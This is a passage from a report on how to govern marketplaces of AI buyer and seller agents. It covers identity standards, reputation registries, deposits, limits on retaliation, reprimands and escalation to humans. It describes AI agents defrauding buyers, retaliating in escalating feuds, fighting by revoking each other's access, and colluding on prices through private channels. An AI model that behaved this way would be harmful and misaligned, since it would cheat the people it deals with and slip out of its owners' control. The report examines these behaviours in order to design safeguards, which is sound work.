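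A digital signature would let a buyer check who issued an identifier. A cheat could still copy a genuine identifier, so the system also has to tie each identifier to the messages of the agent it was issued to.

In one scenario, a shopping agent malfunctions and disrupts several websites. Each site reports the agent's identifier to the company that runs the agent, which sees several complaints about the same instance and can shut down only that instance. Without the identifier, each site could block the agent, but the agent could move on to the next site.

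Existing login systems often make it hard to punish one agent without punishing the rest. *OAuth 2.0 AI Agent Instance Profile* (McGuinness, 2026) describes this problem in OAuth, a common standard for giving software access to online services. A company registers its agent platform once and runs many agents under that registration, so a website can identify the platform but not which of its agents misbehaved.

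McGuinness proposes a required identifier for each instance and an optional field for its model. When an agent starts other agents, their credentials also list the agent that started them, so an offender cannot escape its record by working through helpers.

This is one person's draft, not an adopted standard. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, has adopted a related draft, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), which mostly applies existing standards to agents. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) describes a project that the US standards agency NIST is planning. The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). But the project's first stage covers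 agents inside a company and leaves out external agents from untrusted sources, such as an unknown seller's agent dealing with the repair shop. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) judged it too early to tell whether such systems would work at scale.

An identifier gives an agent a reputation only if others record what that agent did. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (2026) describes Cairn, a system for keeping such records. An agent looks up another agent before dealing with it and rates it afterwards, and every rating goes into a shared log that nobody can rewrite. Capable agents would probably use these records, since the stronger models in Chen's experiments judged each individual by its own conduct when they could.

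Ratings are easy to fake, however. ERC-8004 is a proposed standard for public registries of AI agents, and registries that follow it have run on the Ethereum blockchain since January 2026. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) found that a single false review is enough to give an agent a reputation, and that it costs between $0.0027 and $0.055 depending on the blockchain. According to *AgentValve* (2026), removing suspect reviewers would leave 15.8, 77.9 and 86.8 per cent of rated agents on three blockchains with no reviews.

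One remedy is to group reviewers funded by the same source and limit each group's weight. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) goes further and proposes tying every agent to a verified person or organisation. A registry could then ignore a hundred endorsements from one owner.

### When an agent can discard its name

The work on pseudonyms described earlier showed that a bad record is a weak deterrent if its owner can start again under a new name. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) adds that a good record can tempt a seller to steal, because it attracts business, and the more business a seller handles, the more it can steal before it disappears.

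A hypothetical seller buys phones for $180 and sells them for $200, making $20 on each honest sale. If it takes a buyer's money and keeps the phone, it makes $200, or $180 more. If starting again under a new name costs it $50 in lost business, one fraud leaves it $130 better off. If it cheats on 50 open paid orders, it makes $9,000 more than it would from honest sales and still loses only $50.

Gatta and colleagues propose a deposit that the seller loses if it cheats. In the example, the deposit would have to be at least $130 for one open order and $8,950 for 50, even if the marketplace caught every fraud. Honest sellers would have to put up the same deposit, and might lose it if a parcel went missing. Gatta and colleagues also point out that a larger deposit can reduce an honest seller's effort.

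Agents may treat newcomers worse even without a formal rule. After agents changed groups in one of Chen's experiments, agents on 11 of the 15 models gave about 9 points to an established member of their group and about 1 to a newcomer. If buyers treated new sellers this way, a seller that cheated would lose more by changing its name, but an honest new seller would also find it hard to get started.

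### Limits on retaliation

In the earlier example of ten Claude buyers and ten GPT sellers, one fraud provoked eight more defections when all ten buyers counted it as their own loss. The next table shows what happens if both sides adopt limits.

| Rules that both sides follow | Multiplication factor | Defections in the whole chain |
|---|---|---|
| Every agent counts a shared report as its own loss | 8 | Grows until most of the agents are in conflict |
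| Each offence counts once | 0.8 | 5 |
| Each offence counts once, and generosity rises from 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.6 | 2.5 |
| The same, with harm in reply capped at half the original harm | 0.5 | 2 |

Nearly all the improvement comes from agents counting each offence only once. Once agents do this, a cap on retaliation and more generosity, as in generous tit-for-tat, shorten a quarrel that would have died out anyway.

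Both groups need to limit their retaliation. If the sellers still answer each defection with eight of their own, the buyers can stop the growth only by answering with fewer than one defection for every eight they suffer. A group that limits its retaliation only slightly will therefore stay in a feud with a group that does not limit its own.

A shared record could count offences correctly by linking each report to a transaction number and counting transactions instead of reports. Ten messages about one missing phone would then count as one offence. The record would also need proof of payment, or a competitor could report frauds that never happened.

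Agents don't reliably make this correction themselves. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) describes a group of agents that drew on the same feed of information. The group accepted a false rumour more than half the time, both when it decided by majority vote and when a judge with access to the original material reviewed the reports. The paper suggests recording which evidence supports each conclusion and which connections an agent added itself. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) shows the problem in a simulation without language models, where estimates that treated all reports as independent quickly got worse as reports from one source multiplied.

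Outright lies are another problem. Anthropic had an agent choose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The agent could have caught the liar by comparing the scouts' overlapping reports, but nobody told it that a source might be unreliable. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to about 62 per cent.

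A cap is harder to apply than it looks in the table. A marketplace can't force a buyer to buy, so it could cap fines, bans and entries on shared block lists but not ordinary refusals. The two sides may also disagree about how much harm was done. If each side thinks its losses are twice as large as they are, a cap of one half allows a reply as large as the original offence, and the retaliation no longer dies out.

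Waiting a day before retaliating can help because, in the meantime, the missing phone may turn up, the seller may refund the money, or a person may notice the dispute. Otherwise, each offence would provoke the same reply a day later, and the multiplication factor would stay the same. With a factor of eight and ten-second rounds, the ten buyers and ten sellers could be in open conflict within a minute. If every agent waited a day, it would take several days. But the wait also gives a cheat an extra day to find new victims, so a marketplace might hold the seller's payments during that time.

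### Repairing the damage

Chen also tested ways to repair the betrayal described earlier, in which two members of an agent's own group targeted it. Afterward, either the two offenders apologized, they returned the points they had taken, the rest of the group publicly reprimanded them, or nothing happened.

The agents then had fifteen rounds without further trouble. The table shows how attached the agents were to their group, on a scale from −6 to +6, at the end of the betrayal and after those fifteen rounds. It covers the seven models whose scores Chen lists.

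| Model | No action | Apology | Restitution | Public reprimand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | −2.5 to −2.1 | −2.2 to −0.9 | −2.2 to −0.9 | −2.3 to +0.3 |
| GPT-4o | −2.4 to −2.6 | −2.4 to −1.1 | −2.3 to −1.1 | −2.5 to −0.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | −2.1 to −2.4 | −1.9 to −0.9 | −2.1 to −1.0 | −2.3 to +0.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | −1.5 to −1.3 | −1.3 to −0.1 | −1.3 to +0.3 | −1.2 to +1.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −0.1 to +0.1 | −1.0 to +1.0 | −0.2 to +2.5 | −0.4 to +3.3 |
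| GPT-6 Astra | −3.9 to −3.2 | −3.9 to −2.1 | −3.9 to −2.0 | −3.9 to −0.9 |
| o4-mini | 0.0 to +0.5 | −0.1 to +1.7 | +0.3 to +1.8 | +0.1 to +3.4 |

The reprimand worked best on 14 of the 15 models Chen tested. Apology and restitution were about equally effective, and both were better than doing nothing on nearly every model. The agents' behaviour also changed. On GPT-5.6 Terra, favouritism towards the agent's own group was 9.3 points after a reprimand, 6.9 after restitution, 6.1 after an apology and 2.3 with no action. On the stronger models, victims did not forgive the offender and still gave it about 0 of 10 points, whatever anyone had done to repair the damage.

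Chen's explanation is that agents follow what they see their group do, and a reprimand shows that the group rejects the betrayal. The members who issued the reprimand had previously gone along with the mistreatment, so they were also correcting their own behaviour, which may be a simpler explanation. An apology from the two offenders did not show whether the others had changed.

A group's reprimand can also replace punishment by individuals. In the experiment where a member cheated, every GPT-4.1 agent gave up a point to disown the cheater. The share that did so fell to 67 per cent after the rest of the group publicly condemned the cheater. It fell to 44 per cent when the group excused the cheater instead, but agents also showed less attachment to the group. A drop in individual punishment therefore does not always mean that agents are satisfied with the group's response.

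This evidence all concerns betrayal within a group, so applying it to a dispute between providers is an extrapolation. The repair shop's agent has no attachment to GPT sellers to restore. It might also doubt that a reprimand from them was sincere, since it could not see whether they kept dealing with the offender. Even within a group, repair had the side effect that the GPT-5.6 Terra agents went back to giving outsiders almost nothing.

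Theory suggests that the offender should also cooperate while others still distrust it. *Cooperation thrives when moral judgment matches moral conduct* (Peña, Garcia and Handfield, 2026) examined 1,048,576 combinations of a strategy and a norm for judging others, across three kinds of two-player dilemma. Of the combinations that produced near-full cooperation, only 256 remained stable in every dilemma when errors were extremely rare. All 256 used the same strategy, in which players in good standing cooperate with each other and defect against those in bad standing, while players in bad standing cooperate with everyone to make amends.

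A GPT seller that has cheated would therefore have to deliver honestly to buyers that still treat it badly. This works only if everyone agrees on who is in good standing, which Peña and colleagues assume, so it needs an accurate public record. Their model has no groups, and it does not show whether one seller's good conduct would help another.

### What a provider would have to do

In Fearon and Laitin's model, in-group policing works only if the victim's side believes that the offender's side will punish the offence. For GPT sellers, the provider would have to find the offender, make cheating unprofitable and let others see that it had done so.

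The provider can find the offender only if complaints include the instance's identifier and the transaction number. It can compare these with its own logs to see whether the operator ordered the fraud, an attacker took over the agent, or the model cheated on its own. It also has to link accounts with the same owner, or a banned operator will open another account. Chan and colleagues warn that the companies running agents might not respond to complaints, so a marketplace could set a deadline and suspend a seller whose provider misses it.

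The penalty has to make up for the frauds that nobody catches. If a seller gains $180 by cheating and the provider catches one fraud in four, the seller has to lose at least $720 each time it is caught.

Punishing an agent will not keep buyers from retaliating if they never hear about it, so a provider could publish how many complaints it received, how many it upheld, how long each took and what it did about them, without naming users. McGuinness's draft suggests a way to check such statements, since it distinguishes a platform that vouches for its own agents from an independent party that vouches for them. The provider has an interest in finding its own agents innocent, so disputed cases should go to someone who does not earn money from either side.

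Refunds may matter more to the shop than punishment. In the earlier example, the shop gained $60 from an honest sale and lost $200 to a fraud, so it could accept a fraud risk of up to about 23 per cent. If it recovered its money in 80 per cent of frauds, its average loss per fraud would fall to $40 and it could accept a risk of up to 60 per cent. It would then have a reason to buy from the second GPT seller even if the risk were 42 per cent, as calculated earlier for the case where the first phone might have gone missing by accident.

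A marketplace can make refunds easier by holding the buyer's payment until delivery. Gatta and colleagues describe a standard proposed in February 2026, ERC-8183, under which an evaluator decides whether the seller gets the money or the buyer gets it back. This works only if the evaluator is honest and can tell whether the goods arrived.

### Calling a human

Some disputes have no offender, as in Anthropic's three-way fight between agents over a program. Agents that made truces there often asked for a person to step in. A shared system could make that the normal first response to a conflict. Before an agent undoes another's work or revokes its access, it would have to check who else is working there, post its own instructions and ask for the other agent's. If the instructions conflict, both agents would stop and send both sets to their owners.

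Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could agree on rules in advance, but notes that its success would depend on the agents' instructions and the underlying model's tendency to cooperate. The system could enforce some of these rules by preventing agents from locking each other out without a person's approval.

People cannot review every dispute. If agents report 1,000 a day and each takes five minutes to review, that is 83 hours of work. A marketplace could refund small losses automatically and have people review only large sums, repeated complaints and any action that would shut out a whole group. Shutting out a group deserves a person's attention even when little money is involved, because it affects agents that did nothing wrong.

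### Anonymity and accountability

A marketplace can show buyers each seller's own record while keeping the name of the seller's model to itself. McGuinness's draft allows this, because the model field is optional and services receive only what local policy requires. But the draft also recommends identifiers that are web addresses showing who issued them. If OpenAI issued the identifiers for GPT sellers, every buyer could read the provider's name in the address, which a neutral issuer would avoid.

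It is harder to decide how long an identifier should last. A reputation needs a lasting name, but McGuinness warns that websites can build up a long history linked to that name, and recommends limiting an instance to one task or session. Booth and colleagues ask for public comment on the same choice. One compromise is to give each session its own identifier and attach the reputation to the owner, under a pseudonym that only the marketplace can trace. All the owner's agents would then share the blame for one agent's fraud. This is still group-level attribution, but the blame falls on the owner, who can change the agents' instructions or stop using them.

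### Forgiveness and exploitation

Forgiveness also depends on knowing who owns an agent. If a marketplace leaves every new seller's first fraud unpunished, an owner with 100 accounts can use each one to steal $200 from a different buyer, or $20,000 in all. Counting offences by owner would leave only the first of those frauds unpunished.

Unconditional forgiveness causes problems even with permanent names. In the systems that Peña and colleagues found stable in every dilemma, a player in good standing loses that standing by cooperating with a player in bad standing. Without this rule, players that always cooperate can spread in some dilemmas. A marketplace that copied the rule would punish buyers for cooperating with a known cheat, which could pull uninvolved buyers into a dispute. It would be safer to let buyers forgive at their own expense and to leave penalties to the marketplace.

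Retaliation may not deter agents much. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* compared simulated agents with people in a game where players contribute to a common fund and can pay to punish one another. The option to punish raised people's contributions in the last round by about twelve tokens, but lowered the agents' contributions by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens. If agents in markets behave similarly, limiting retaliation between them would lose little deterrence, and deposits or penalties for their owners would be more useful.

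### Harmony and collusion

Several of these designs help agents coordinate, which could also help sellers fix prices. A forum for settling disputes could carry price agreements, as the private channel did in Anthropic's pricing experiment. A marketplace could restrict complaints to a form with a transaction number, an amount and evidence, but this might not prevent coordination on prices, since the sellers in that experiment also matched prices through a public list.

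Policing within a group has the same weakness. Sellers that can reprimand or exclude a colleague for fraud can also punish one for charging less than the rest. Buyers would then see few quarrels but pay higher prices. The group should therefore be allowed to punish only harm to outsiders, and an excluded seller should be able to appeal to the marketplace. The marketplace would also have to watch for identical prices.
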